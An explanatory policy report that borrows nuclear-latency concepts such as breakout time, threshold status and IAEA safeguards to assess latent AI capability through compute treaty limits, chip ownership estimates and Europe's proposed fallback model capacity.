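# Latent AI capability: how to assess, monitor and reduce it in chips, cloud access, staff and model weights

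## What nuclear latency is and how it is measured

An actor has latent capability when it has not produced something but has the means to do so quickly. The idea comes from the study of nuclear weapons. A state without a bomb may have reactors, a plant that makes bomb-usable material and physicists who understand weapons, and other governments then have to treat it differently from a state that has none of these. Similarly, a government or company that has never built an artificial intelligence (AI) model at the frontier, the level of the most capable models at a given date, may still have chips, rented computing power, experienced engineers or copies of other developers' models that would let it reach that level quickly.

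Nuclear analysts have worked on the problem of latent capability for about fifty years. Their definitions, measures and some of their mistakes are a useful place to begin.

### Latency, hedging and threshold status

The simplest definition of nuclear latency, from Tristan Volpe's *Leveraging Latency* (2023), is the technical capacity to build the bomb. Matthew Fuhrmann's *Influence Without Arms* (2024) applies the term to states that have this capacity and have so far chosen not to use it. Joseph Pilat's *Exploring Nuclear Latency*, the report of a 2014 workshop, also includes money, expertise and tacit knowledge, which is skill learned by practice and hard to pass on in writing.

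Scott Sagan (2010), in *Nuclear Latency and Nuclear Proliferation*, treats latency as the time a state would need to develop a weapon from its current position if it chose to. This is close to breakout time, the time between deciding to build a capability and having it. Sagan distinguishes latency from self-sufficiency, which is whether a state could eventually develop a weapon without outside help. A rich industrial country with no way of making bomb material may score well on self-sufficiency but still be years from a weapon.

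Hedging involves intention: a hedging state builds up the capabilities it would need for a nuclear weapon but deliberately holds back from the weapon itself. In *Never Say Never Again* (2002), Ariel Levite used the idea to help explain why the dozens of nuclear-armed states that people feared in the 1960s had not appeared. In *Demystifying the Nuclear Threshold* (2026), Levite and Dalton put the hedging states closest to a weapon in a separate category, threshold states, which could have a first nuclear device some three to six months after deciding to get one. They place ordinary hedging more than six months from a weapon and latency more than two years, and they reserve the word latency for capabilities that accumulate without any plan for a weapons option.

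That scheme ties distance to intention, but a state can be close to a weapon without planning to build one. According to Levite and Dalton, Japan could probably develop nuclear weapons within months, yet there is little public evidence of active plans for a weapons option. Japan is therefore at or near the threshold if judged by time, but only latent if judged by intention. It is safer to define latent capability by the means an actor has, whatever their purpose, and threshold status as the extreme case, in which only a decision and a short, known effort remain. Showing that the actor is hedging then requires separate evidence.

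A state can also stay at the nuclear threshold for years. Levite and Dalton judge that India was there before its "peaceful" nuclear explosion of 1974 and probably stayed there until it decided to manufacture weapons in the late 1980s or early 1990s.

The number of states that have been latent depends heavily on what one counts. Fuhrmann and Tkach (2015), in *Almost nuclear*, found that 31 countries developed the capacity to build nuclear bombs between 1939 and 2012, and 10 of them went on to acquire arsenals. Fuhrmann's later database covers about 250 sites in 33 countries for uranium enrichment or plutonium reprocessing, the two processes that yield bomb material. Far fewer than 33 states are close to a bomb at any one time, because these totals are cumulative and the sites range from laboratories to commercial plants.

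Older counts were higher because they measured the wrong things. Sagan traces the problem to a 1984 study by Stephen Meyer, who used ten indicators of industrial and technical strength. Meyer could not directly observe whether a country had competent nuclear engineers, so he checked whether it had run a research reactor for three years. For explosives and electronics specialists, he checked whether it manufactured cars, or assembled cars and made radios and televisions. He counted 34 latent states in 1982. Richard Stoll updated the data, assumed that any state could buy uranium on the open market, and counted 48 for 1992.

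The results were odd as well as high. North Korea failed Stoll's test in 1992, after it had removed plutonium-bearing fuel rods from its reactor. A refined index by Dong-Joon Jo and Erik Gartzke placed Trinidad and Tobago above North Korea in 2001, five years before North Korea's first nuclear test. Sagan argues that these indices counted whatever was easy to find and left out the one input every bomb needs, highly enriched uranium or plutonium. Fuhrmann also considers obtaining this material by far the hardest of the three main steps to a deliverable weapon. The other two are making the material into a device and fitting the device to a missile or aircraft.

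Estimates of breakout time also have problems. In 1977, Albert Wohlstetter's team estimated that states already holding bomb material would need one year, states with only a reactor would need four, and states starting from nothing would need at least six. A 2006 study by Robert Harney and colleagues divided the work into 196 tasks and estimated that a first batch of six weapons would take about 260 weeks under a crash program and 338 weeks at a normal pace. Sagan points out that both teams based their estimates on American experience. The 2006 schedule includes 40 weeks to finalize the weapon's design, which a government with a simple or stolen design could largely skip. Sagan doubts that a general measure of latency is possible, since states that start from the same technical position will move at different speeds. Christopher Ford (2024), in *Nuclear "Latency" and its Discontents*, accepts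 that latency is real but calls it a "somewhat slippery" concept.

Nuclear latency matters even if the state never builds a bomb. According to Fuhrmann, a latent state can deter a rival by threatening to build weapons, by threatening to build and use them after a delay, or by leaving the rival unsure whether it already has one. He also followed pairs of rival states from 1946 to 2010, using United Nations votes to measure how similar their foreign policies were. After one rival gained enrichment or reprocessing, similarity rose by 8 to 12 percent if its nuclear program was restrained, and fell by 10 to 32 percent if it was racing for a weapon. UN votes are a distant proxy for deterrence, and classifying programs as restrained or racing requires judging intentions, which outsiders often get wrong at the time. Still, these results fit Volpe's argument that more latency does not always bring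 more leverage, because a state needs enough capacity to make its threat believable, but too much capacity means its promise of restraint is no longer credible.

### Why latency troubles supply controls

Producing fuel for power stations requires much of the same equipment as producing a nuclear bomb. Natural uranium is only about 0.7 percent uranium-235, the isotope that can sustain a chain reaction, according to the 2025 yearbook of the Stockholm institute SIPRI. Enrichment raises that share, usually in gas centrifuges. Below 20 percent, the product is low-enriched uranium, the usual reactor fuel; further enrichment makes it usable in weapons. Reprocessing chemically separates plutonium and leftover uranium from spent reactor fuel. It also has a civilian purpose, because today's reactors use only about 5 percent of their uranium's energy potential before operators replace it, according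 to Pochon (Carnegie Endowment, 2026).

Governments can acquire latency for reasons unrelated to weapons. Russia has more than 40 percent of the world's enrichment capacity, and the United States will ban imports of Russian enriched uranium from 2028. The S. Rajaratnam School of International Studies in Singapore (RSIS, 2026) reports that countries are considering building their own enrichment plants as insurance against a supply shock.

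International law permits nuclear latency. Under the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT), states without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them, but Article IV recognizes an "inalienable right" to peaceful nuclear energy. Sagan notes that many of these states see tighter international control of enrichment and reprocessing as an encroachment on that right. In 1977, Wohlstetter's team described this gap as "nearing the bomb without breaking promises not to make it". A state can also leave the treaty on ninety days' notice. Levite and Dalton think a ban on threshold status would be politically, legally and technically infeasible. They would rather require more transparency from states that reach it.

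Export controls are another tool, and scholars disagree about how useful they are. Stoll argued that once a state has latent capacity, it is very difficult, perhaps impossible, to deny it nuclear weapons, because it no longer needs anything from abroad. Jacques Hymans concluded that supply controls were becoming less useful and that harsher ones would mainly cause resentment. Sagan replies that both relied on the inflated counts. No nuclear-armed state has been fully self-sufficient. Even the United States and the Soviet Union had help from foreign scientists, and the Soviet Union also had help from spies.

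The historical record supports Sagan for the period before a state has a working plant. He cites a 2005 study by the Pacific Northwest National Laboratory, which found that of 18 countries interested in centrifuge enrichment, only seven had produced material, after 14 years on average. For reprocessing, 13 of 19 succeeded, after an average of ten years. Those delays reflect technical difficulty as well as export denial, and Sagan warns against treating them as forecasts, but they leave a good deal of time for a refused export to matter. Once the plant runs, Stoll is right that refusing to sell a state what it already makes achieves little. Outsiders can then only monitor the material and try to notice in time if someone takes it.

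### What the inspectors measure

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) monitors the peaceful nuclear programs of states without nuclear weapons through a system of inspection and accounting called safeguards. Safeguards are based on an amount of nuclear material and two lengths of time.

The IAEA's *Safeguards Glossary* (2022) defines a significant quantity as the approximate amount of nuclear material for which one cannot exclude the possibility of making a nuclear explosive device. This is 8 kg for plutonium and, for highly enriched uranium, an amount containing 25 kg of uranium-235. These figures allow for material lost in processing, so they differ from the critical mass, which is the least material that will sustain a chain reaction.

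Conversion time is how long it would take to turn a given form of material into the finished metal parts of a device, and it depends on the material's chemistry. Plutonium metal needs little more than shaping, but plutonium oxide has to be reduced to metal, and plutonium in spent fuel first has to be extracted from intensely radioactive rods. The estimates make the worst-case assumptions that all the necessary facilities exist, that the state has tested its processes, perhaps on dummy parts, and that it has already built and tested the rest of the device. They exclude the time needed to move the material to the workshop and assemble the weapon.

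In the 2001 edition of the IAEA's safeguards glossary, detection time is the longest period that may pass between the diversion of material and its discovery, and it should roughly match the conversion time. The agency used this guideline to set detection goals for three categories of material, and those goals determine how often inspectors visit.

| Form of material | Significant quantity | Conversion time | Detection goal (2001) |
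|---|---|---|---|
| Plutonium or highly enriched uranium, as metal | 8 kg plutonium or 25 kg uranium-235 | 7–10 days | 1 month |
| The same, as unirradiated oxide or mixed fuel | As above | 1–3 weeks | 1 month |
| The same, in irradiated fuel | As above | 1–3 months | 3 months |
| Low-enriched uranium | 75 kg uranium-235 | 3–12 months | 1 year |

In every row, the deadline falls at or beyond the slow end of the conversion time. A fully prepared state that diverted plutonium metal could have its parts ready in ten days, and inspectors could detect the diversion on day thirty and still meet their goal. By then, the response window (the time others have to detect a breakout and act before it succeeds) would have closed or nearly closed. However, the goals are outer limits, inspectors may notice sooner, and few states would start with everything else in place. The 2001 goals applied only to states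 that the IAEA had not concluded were free of undeclared nuclear material and activities; it could accept longer intervals for other states. The 2022 edition describes detection time more loosely, as an estimate of the time available to detect a step towards weapons material, and the IAEA uses it to plan how often to inspect.

### A worked example: the plutonium in Japan

Japan publishes its plutonium holdings every year. The Office for Atomic Energy Policy's *The Status Report on Plutonium Management in Japan* (2026) puts the separated plutonium inside the country at 9,911 kg at the end of 2025. Dividing by the significant quantity gives

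9,911 kg ÷ 8 kg ≈ 1,239 significant quantities.

The division supports only the claim that a lack of plutonium would not stop Japan from building bombs. It does not show that Japan could build 1,239 of them.

The figure excludes 34,481 kg that Japanese utilities own but store in Britain and France. This is enough for another 4,310 significant quantities, though Japan can't access it immediately. The figure also excludes about 201 tonnes in spent fuel in Japan, which would need reprocessing first. The counted stock, however, is mostly mixed plutonium-uranium oxide, as powder or finished reactor fuel, so its conversion time is one to three weeks rather than the 7–10 days for metal. Only about two thirds of it (6,637 kg) is fissile plutonium, but the 8 kg rule applies to total plutonium of almost any isotopic mix.

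Changes in the total can also mislead analysts about latent capability. Japan's domestic plutonium stock grew by 15 percent in 2025, an increase of 1,277 kg or about 160 significant quantities, although Japan separated no plutonium that year. The growth came from a delivery of finished reactor fuel from France for the Takahama power station.

The figure also doesn't account for inspection. All this material is under IAEA safeguards, and in June 2026 the agency reported finding no sign of diversion or undeclared nuclear activity in Japan in 2025. At the reprocessing plants, the recorded and measured stocks differed by 3.2 kg, less than half a significant quantity.

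Most importantly, a country's stock of material does not by itself determine its breakout time. Outside observers often say Japan would need six months to a year to develop nuclear weapons. An internal Japanese government study, which Sagan cites from press reports, put it at three to five years. The two estimates have different end points. The government study allowed time for a new breeder reactor, a larger reprocessing plant and a prototype warhead small enough for a missile. A single crude device would require much less. Any estimate of breakout time therefore needs a stated end point, which will be harder to define for AI because the frontier keeps advancing.

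### Terms for AI

Developers train an AI model by running software that processes enormous amounts of text, images or other data and repeatedly adjusts the model's internal numbers to improve its outputs. Training a frontier model uses a very large number of chips for weeks or months. Each use of the finished model, to answer a question or carry out a task, takes far less computing, but serving millions of users or running thousands of copies simultaneously also requires a great many chips.

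A model's weights are the numbers that training adjusts. They fit in a computer file, and anyone with the file and enough chips can run the model without repeating the training. A thief can copy the file without removing anything from the inventory.

Compute is shorthand for the computing power used to train or run models. Its basic unit is the FLOP, one arithmetic operation such as an addition or a multiplication. The size of a training run is measured in total FLOP. These totals are so large that people write them as powers of ten, so 10^26 FLOP is a one followed by 26 zeros. A chip's speed is measured in FLOP per second.

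Chips differ in speed, so analysts convert mixed collections into a common unit. An H100-equivalent (H100e) is a quantity of chips with the same peak arithmetic speed as one H100, a chip introduced by the American company Nvidia in 2022. An H100 can perform roughly 10^15 operations per second at the precision common in training. A thousand chips, each twice as fast as an H100, count as 2,000 H100e. The unit doesn't account for differences in memory or in the connections between chips, both of which affect how much of the peak speed a developer can use.

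A data center is a building or campus that houses chips and supplies them with electricity, cooling and network links. For a large training run, the links matter as much as the floor space because thousands of chips must continually exchange results to work as one machine.

Cloud computing is the rental of such machines over a network. The customer sends in data and programs and gets back results, and may be in a different country from the data center, which is known as remote access. A count of the chips in a country can therefore miss computing power that its companies rent abroad and include power that foreigners are using.

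## Choosing the AI threshold to measure against

Artificial general intelligence (AGI), the popular choice of end point for AI, is too vague to measure. It roughly means AI that can do most of what people can do. In *The term AGI is almost useless*, Toner (2026) recommends naming a specific milestone and explaining why reaching it would matter. Four milestones are useful for judging latent capability: matching the frontier, reaching a fixed dangerous capability, exceeding a treaty limit on compute, and replacing a foreign model after losing access to it. An actor may be close to one and far from the others.

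### Matching the frontier

A threshold set at the frontier rises whenever a leading developer improves its best model. In late 2026, American companies hold the lead and Chinese companies are their closest challengers. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) estimated in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* that if the United States alone paused development, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months, and that if both countries stopped, another actor would probably catch up in a couple of years. On these figures, hardly anyone outside the United States is near the threshold except the leading Chinese developers.

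Both estimates assume that the leader stops improving, which it normally doesn't. Suppose a developer is six months behind and improves r times as fast as the leader. It will reach the leader's present level in 6/r months but catch up with the leader only after 6/(r − 1) months. If r is 1.5, it reaches the present level in 4 months and catches up in 12. If r is 1, it reaches the present level in six months and never catches up. Breakout time therefore depends on the developer's relative speed and the chosen threshold, as well as on its lag.

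Outsiders can usually tell whether a released model matches the frontier, because they can test it against the leading models. Unreleased models are harder to assess. Anthropic, a leading American developer, first gave its Mythos model to a selected group of users in 2026 (Bove, 2026, *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*). Only later did it offer the general public Fable, a version with the same underlying capabilities and more safeguards. Until then, anyone who judged the frontier by public models put it too low. Such estimates understate how far a challenger is behind the true frontier, unless the challenger also has a stronger unreleased model.

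### Reaching a fixed dangerous capability

A model that let an amateur break into well-defended computer systems would be dangerous whoever had it, even if the leading developers had moved on to something much stronger. Abilities like this set a fixed threshold, like the IAEA's 8 kg of plutonium, which does not change when another state designs a better warhead. But as training methods improve, reaching the threshold takes fewer chips, so the number of actors near it keeps growing.

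The gap between closed and open-weight models gives a rough idea of who is near the threshold now. *Towards European open digital ecosystems*, from the European think tank CFG, cites an average gap of about three months on a general index of capabilities. CEPS (2026), another think tank, puts it at six months. Anthropic's customers were already using the current versions, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, by mid-June 2026. If the gap is three months, open-weight developers matched those models by mid-September; if it is six, they will match them by mid-December. This is a projection, and the gap in one dangerous skill may differ from the gap on a general index. But once someone publishes a model's weights, its capabilities are no longer confined to its developer.

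CEPS suggests using the interval to let defenders prepare. It also points out that early access to Mythos went to companies that were already large and well connected, such as Amazon, Apple and Nvidia. For a hospital or a small government, the response window may in effect begin when the open-weight version comes out.

Crossing a threshold is only partly observable. A developer can test its own model for a dangerous skill, but Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025), in *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, object that such tests miss dangers nobody thought to look for. Scher and colleagues add that nobody can confidently predict a model's abilities before training it. Outsiders can see when a developer publishes weights, but they generally cannot see who then uses them or for what.

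### Exceeding a compute limit in a treaty

Because capabilities are hard to predict, several proposed AI treaties limit training compute instead. Governments have not adopted any of them. In *How to Catch a GPU*, Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) compared eight proposals and found that four gave numerical limits. Those four are by Scher and colleagues, Al Ramiah and colleagues, Andrea Miotti and colleagues (2025), and Anthony Aguirre (2025).

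| Proposal | Bans training runs above | Licenses or monitors runs above | Limits on a single cluster of chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues | 10^24 FLOP (10^23 for further training of existing models) | 10^22 FLOP | Monitoring above 16 H100e |
| Al Ramiah and colleagues | 10^25 FLOP | Not set | Not set |
| Miotti and colleagues | 10^27 FLOP | 10^25 FLOP | License above 10^17 FLOP per second, ban above 10^19 |
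| Aguirre | 10^27 FLOP | 10^25 FLOP | License above 10^18 FLOP per second, ban above 10^20 |

The second row is open to dispute. Koopmanschap and Barten list 10^25 FLOP as the threshold for a ban, but Al Ramiah and colleagues give it as an example of an initial ceiling that would trigger closer scrutiny. Koopmanschap co-wrote both papers.

The limits range from 10^22 to 10^27 FLOP, a factor of 100,000, partly because they cover two kinds of rule. Bans on new models range from 10^24 to 10^27 FLOP and licensing or monitoring rules from 10^22 to 10^25 FLOP, so each kind varies by a factor of 1,000.

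Much of the remaining difference depends on how much existing AI development the drafters are willing to forbid. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) placed the frontier at the time at about 10^25 FLOP. A limit ten times higher would apply only to models with new and unpredictable abilities, while one ten times lower would be more cautious but might burden harmless work. Scher and colleagues deliberately chose a lower limit, just below the roughly 3 × 10^24 FLOP used to train the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3. They want the margin because better algorithms will make future models more capable for the same compute. They cite a precedent from arms control, the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, which obliged its members to scrap dozens of large warships they already had.

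Drafters also disagree about which computing to count. According to *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025), some would count only a model's initial training, while others would add later training and even the computing needed to run the finished model. Scher and colleagues set a separate limit of 10^23 FLOP to deal with existing models. By mid-2025, between 50 and 100 models had passed 10^24 FLOP, and developers had published the weights of many of them. A treaty could not stop people from running the published models, but it could forbid large modifications.

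The limits on clusters matter because they set a minimum breakout time. Scher and colleagues calculate that 16 H100s, using low-precision arithmetic at half their peak speed, would take 7.3 days to reach 10^22 FLOP and two years to reach 10^24. Someone with an unmonitored cluster of the largest permitted size could therefore do small experiments, but a forbidden run would be impractically slow. The same division shows a large difference between the two plans with the highest limits. At Miotti's maximum speed, a run of 10^27 FLOP takes

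10^27 ÷ 10^19 = 10^8 seconds, or about 3.2 years.

At Aguirre's, it takes 10^7 seconds, or about 116 days. Real clusters run below their rated speed, which would lengthen both times, and a violator who linked several clusters would shorten them.

Who counts as a threshold actor depends almost entirely on the limit chosen. At the chip speed Scher and colleagues assume, exceeding 10^24 FLOP within 100 days takes about 117 H100s, worth less than $4 million at 2025 prices. Many companies and universities could afford that. Exceeding 10^27 FLOP in the same time takes about 117,000 H100s, which only the operators of very large data centers have. A treaty would also create threshold actors on its first day, because a developer that stops large training runs still has its chips, staff and methods.

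Outsiders could also notice a violation of the higher limit much more easily. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that satellites can reliably find data centers of about 10,000 H100e or more if nobody is trying to hide them. A center of that size could complete roughly 9 × 10^25 FLOP in 100 days. Someone breaking a limit of 10^24 or 10^25 FLOP could use a much smaller center.

The capability that a fixed compute limit permits rises as algorithms improve, so the limit has to fall to keep that capability constant. Al Ramiah and colleagues suggest lowering it whenever a new model matches an earlier one's performance with less compute.

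### Replacing a foreign model after a cutoff

Ward-Jackson and McBride (2026), in *How Nuclear Deterrence Can Inform Europe’s AI Strategy*, apply the idea of latency to countries that depend on other countries' AI. They think Europe cannot afford to compete at the frontier, and they cite an estimate that a fully European set of digital technologies would take $300 billion and ten years. But if Europe only buys American AI, it has no fallback when supply stops. They recommend "AI latency", the ability to build a good-enough model quickly in a crisis. In nuclear terms this is closer to hedging than to latency, because Europe would be developing the option deliberately.

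Ward-Jackson and McBride's plan has five elements. A permanent laboratory would practice distilling and adapting open-weight models, much as Singapore's state-backed SEA-LION program does. Participating countries would share datasets and computing power on their own territory. They would train and keep people who understand every stage of building a model. Their governments would buy open-source AI and regularly practice switching between suppliers. The countries would also agree in advance on what triggers a full-scale effort. Ward-Jackson and McBride don't expect all of Europe to join and would start with willing countries that already have some national base, such as the AI company Mistral in France or the AI Security Institute in Britain.

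The trigger may be the hardest part to agree on. Ward-Jackson and McBride suggest as triggers sudden export restrictions, diverging regulation, or a loss of access to hosted models that affects critical sectors. They want a commitment like NATO's Article 5, which treats an attack on one member as an attack on all, because governments that wait until a crisis to debate the trigger may do nothing.

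A test came a month later, on June 12, 2026, when Anthropic announced that the US government had ordered it to suspend access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for all foreign nationals, according to AsiaOne's *Anthropic disables top-tier AI models after US order limiting foreign access* (2026). The order covered foreigners inside the United States, including Anthropic employees, so the company turned the models off for everyone. Bove reports that the government first let more than 100 American companies and federal agencies use Mythos again, and that Anthropic announced the return of general access on June 30.

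This was clearly a sudden export restriction, but it would have been a poor reason to start building a European model, because it lasted 18 days and covered two models from one company. Practice at switching suppliers would have helped a European ministry, and so would an adapted open-weight model that was already running, but a new training run would not have finished in time. A workable trigger would have to specify how many suppliers have cut access, which services have lost it, and for how long.

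By this standard, a European country with Mistral-like expertise may already be close to the threshold, since open-weight models are available and only months behind the leading ones. But delivering a service takes more than a model. CFG argues that the leading providers' advantage increasingly lies in the surrounding infrastructure, safety tools and legal compliance, and that Europe struggles to keep the engineers who could build these. Ward-Jackson and McBride don't estimate how long replacement would take. A government could find out by moving a real service to the substitute for a week, which makes this the easiest of the four thresholds to check openly.

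The threshold will rise as public services come to rely on stronger models. The supply of substitutes could also end. In the "Europe 2031" scenario, as Frederike summarizes it in *Europe 2031 is a bet not a forecast*, Washington and Beijing ban open models outright. Europe could keep the models it had already downloaded, but they would gradually fall behind newer ones.

Other researchers see the same capacity as a danger. *Beyond the Binary* (2026), also from CFG, found that developers have no common standard for deciding when to release an advanced model openly. CFG warns that once they release one, nobody can contain it, and others can retrain it to get around its safeguards. The European plan also conflicts with the strictest treaty proposal, by Scher and colleagues. If a good-enough model needed as much training compute as DeepSeek-V3, building it from scratch would take three times the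 compute the treaty would allow. Inspectors would consider that a breakout, even if a European government intended it as insurance.

In *What Good Is a Nuclear Threshold Capability?*, Brewer (2026) notes that nuclear latency can likewise deter a state's adversaries but also invite a preventive attack, and uses Iran's experience between 2023 and 2025 to examine how hedging states try to exploit it. An attack on a European laboratory seems far-fetched, and a substitute for office software threatens nobody. The risk depends mostly on what the laboratory produces. Adapting a model that anyone can already download adds little risk, whereas training a stronger one and publishing its weights could add a great deal. Most of Ward-Jackson and McBride's plan is the safer kind of work, but their crisis option includes building a new general-purpose model.

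### Whether AI has a threshold at all

*AGI is not a milestone*, an essay in the newsletter AI Snake Oil, rejects the comparison between AGI and nuclear weapons. It argues that building a bomb was a sensible milestone for the Manhattan Project because an explosion is unmistakable and has immediate effects, neither of which is true of AGI. Definitions of AGI based on economic impact describe the world more than the model, those based on humanlike thinking are hard to test, and those based on benchmarks reward developers for passing the benchmark. Some commentators thought OpenAI's 2025 model o3 was already AGI, while others saw only a modest improvement. If experts cannot tell whether a model is AGI, it seems misleading to say that anyone is close to building it.

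But the nuclear line is also disputed. In 2012 President Barack Obama said the United States would not accept Iran having a nuclear weapon, while Israeli Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu wanted to stop Iran from acquiring even the capability to build one. *Iran and the Nuclear Threshold* (Hymans and Gratias, 2013) traces the difference to two ideas of when a state has effectively gone nuclear. Netanyahu's position treats one significant quantity of highly enriched uranium as practically equivalent to a bomb, while Obama's assumes that Iran would test a device before relying on it. Israeli officials drew their line even earlier, at 240 kg of uranium enriched to 20 percent, which would have left Iran one to two months from a significant quantity of weapon-grade material.

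Each measure misclassifies some countries. A test-based line excludes Israel, which almost certainly has working weapons that it never tested. A material-based line wrongly includes Japan. Hymans and Gratias point out that Washington also misjudged North Korea by relying on material. The Clinton and George W. Bush administrations believed that North Korea's plutonium had already given it one or two weapons in the early 1990s, yet its first test, in 2006, fizzled. Hymans and Gratias prefer the test-based line because outsiders can see a test and need to guess less. Even after a successful test, a country may have more work to do. After its 1998 explosions, India needed several more months of engineering and a missile test before it was confident in its weapons.

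Levite and Dalton find that nuclear analysts still have no agreed measure of the threshold and mostly track bomb material, because it is the easiest part of a weapons program to count. Training compute is also easy to count but, like Japan's plutonium, is only a partial measure of latent capability.

Governments have made serious decisions about nuclear thresholds despite all this, so a concept can be useful without a natural dividing line. The comparison only partly applies to AI, because nuclear analysts are arguing over events that someone could in principle confirm, such as a test or the production of 25 kg of uranium-235, and AGI has no equivalent. The objection is therefore a good reason not to measure breakout time to AGI, but it is much weaker against a compute limit, a specified dangerous task or a trial replacement of a foreign model. Leaving the line vague also has risks. In Perry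 World House's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), Sarah Kreps argues that a long period of uncertainty before AGI makes miscalculation between states more likely.

### Fixed thresholds for harm, moving thresholds for rivalry

The right threshold depends on the purpose of the assessment. An assessment of whether an actor could cause a particular harm should use a fixed threshold. A developer that always stays a year behind the frontier never reaches a threshold that moves with the frontier, but it acquires every dangerous capability a year after the leader does. Treaty limits also aim to prevent particular harms, so drafters should hold the dangerous capability constant and lower the FLOP limit as methods improve.

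If the question is whether an actor could overtake or keep up with a competitor, the threshold should rise as the best models improve. A country that only matches the best models of 2025 is not a rival to one with the best models of 2026. If the question is whether a country could replace a foreign model, the threshold should be somewhere between fixed and moving, such as a list of services that have to keep running, which the government updates as those services change.

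## Counting chips and converting them into training runs

Chips are the easiest part of latent AI capability to count. An analyst can estimate how many chips an actor has, work out the largest training run the actor could complete in a set time, and compare that run with a compute limit or with the training run of a frontier model. The arithmetic is simple, but some of the inputs are very uncertain. Judging how many of the chips could work together on one run is often harder than estimating how many exist.

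### From chips to a training run

The first step is to count each type of chip separately and convert it to H100e. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners*, a public dataset from a research group that tracks AI hardware, bases the conversion on peak 8-bit operations per second. (Operations on 8-bit numbers are less precise than on 16-bit numbers, but faster.)

The analyst then subtracts the chips that could not take part in the run. Some may still be in crates, some may be doing work that the owner cannot interrupt, and some may be in the wrong place or of the wrong type to link with the others. The rest go into the formula

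training compute (FLOP) = chips × peak speed × utilization × seconds.

Utilization is the share of peak speed that becomes useful work. It is always well below 100 percent because chips spend time waiting for data from memory and from each other. An H100's peak speed is about 10^15 FLOP per second at 16-bit precision. At 40 percent utilization, which is assumed here, it does about 4 × 10^14 useful FLOP per second. Ninety days is about 7.8 million seconds, so each chip contributes

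4 × 10^14 × 7.8 × 10^6 ≈ 3.1 × 10^21 FLOP.

The largest training run known to Epoch AI produced Grok 4, which xAI released in July 2025. The run took about 5 × 10^26 FLOP, and about 160,000 H100e could repeat it in 90 days. Grok 4 is now well behind the frontier. Epoch AI finds that training compute for frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. On that trend, the largest runs of mid-2026 would have taken about 2.5 × 10^27 FLOP, or 800,000 H100e for 90 days.

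| Chips (H100e) | Training compute in 90 days | Relative to Grok 4 | Relative to the mid-2026 trend |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 3 × 10^25 FLOP | 6% | 1% |
| 100,000 | 3 × 10^26 FLOP | 60% | 12% |
| 1,000,000 | 3 × 10^27 FLOP | 6 times | 1.2 times |

The last column is an extrapolation. Leading developers know how much compute they used to train their models but generally don't publish it, and Ritchie (2026), in *AI leaders say they want to be transparent*, urges them to do so. Outside estimates can be imprecise even for older models. Epoch AI estimates that training Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, from 2025, took 1.5 × 10^26 FLOP, but labels the figure speculative and gives a probable range of 5 × 10^25 to 2 × 10^26.

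The formula's results depend on its assumptions about arithmetic precision and training time. The treaty calculations by Scher and colleagues use low-precision arithmetic at half of peak speed, or about 10^15 useful FLOP per second, which makes every result about two and a half times larger. An inspector looking for the worst case should use their figure. An actor willing to train for 180 days needs half as many chips, and according to Epoch AI, longer runs account for about a third of the growth in training compute since 2018.

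The formula also covers only a run that works the first time, but developers experiment a great deal beforehand. According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), research and experiments, rather than final training runs, used most of OpenAI's development compute in 2024. A follower can skip some of those experiments by copying published methods, but probably not all.

### Who owns the world's chips

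At the end of 2025, Google held about 5 million H100e, roughly a quarter of the world's total, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026). Most of Google's share came from its own TPU chips. Google, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71 percent of the total, up from 63 percent at the start of 2024, by Epoch AI's count. Chinese companies owned just over 5 percent, excluding smuggled chips and chips rented abroad.

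Chip ownership is a poor guide to who trains the leading models, because OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all their computing power from companies such as Microsoft and Amazon. Epoch AI therefore estimates separately how much computing power the five leading American developers use. The last column below shows what each developer could do in 90 days with half its chips, because OpenAI split its computing power about equally between development and serving customers in 2025.

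| Developer | H100e in use, December 2025 | 90% range | 90-day run on half of them |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1,743,000 | 1,251,000–2,185,000 | 2.7 × 10^27 FLOP |
| Google DeepMind | 1,583,000 | 1,008,000–2,549,000 | 2.5 × 10^27 FLOP |
| Anthropic | 1,190,000 | 842,000–1,717,000 | 1.9 × 10^27 FLOP |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 996,000 | 606,000–1,638,000 | 1.5 × 10^27 FLOP |
| SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) | 615,000 | 551,000–700,000 | 1.0 × 10^27 FLOP |

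These are upper limits, since none of the five has all its chips in one place. Still, each of them had enough chips to exceed Grok 4's compute. The five together used about 6 million H100e, less than a third of the world's total, so a great many chips belong to companies that have never trained a frontier model.

The newest figures by country come from Epoch AI's *AI chips* pages, which estimate that the United States has 72 percent of the AI compute acquired since 2022 and China about 10 percent, using customs records and estimates of China's own production. The Taiwanese journalist 何 (2026) uses the same data to report in *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距* that the American share of new compute reached 78 percent in the first half of 2026. China has about 18 percent of the world's chips, almost twice its share of compute, because it relies more on slower chips.

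China's share of the world's AI computing power is 5 percent in one Epoch AI dataset and 10 percent in the other, and smuggling probably explains most of the difference. Epoch AI's median estimate is that chips equivalent to 660,000 H100s have been smuggled into China. Adding these to the roughly 1.2 million H100 equivalents that China bought legally or made itself brings its share of the world's 20 million to about 9 percent.

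These figures go out of date quickly. Epoch AI finds that the computing power added each quarter has grown about 2.5 times a year since 2024. In the third quarter of 2026 alone, Broadcom, which supplies TPUs to Google, shipped TPUs equal to about 2 million H100e, more than the best estimates of all the AI computing power inside China at the end of 2025.

### How many chips are in China

*How Much Compute Does China Have?* (April 2026), from the newsletter ChinaTalk, is the most detailed public attempt to count China's chips. It adds up the chips from each source of supply.

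| Source of chips | Median estimate (H100e) | 90% range |
|---|---|---|
| Legal imports | 460,000 | 395,000–570,000 |
| Smuggled | 452,000 | 193,500–1,345,000 |
| Made in China | 904,000 | 560,000–1,100,000 |
| Total inside China | 1,816,000 | Not given |

ChinaTalk's headline figure is higher, at 2.8 million, because it includes about a million H100e that Chinese companies rent in other countries.

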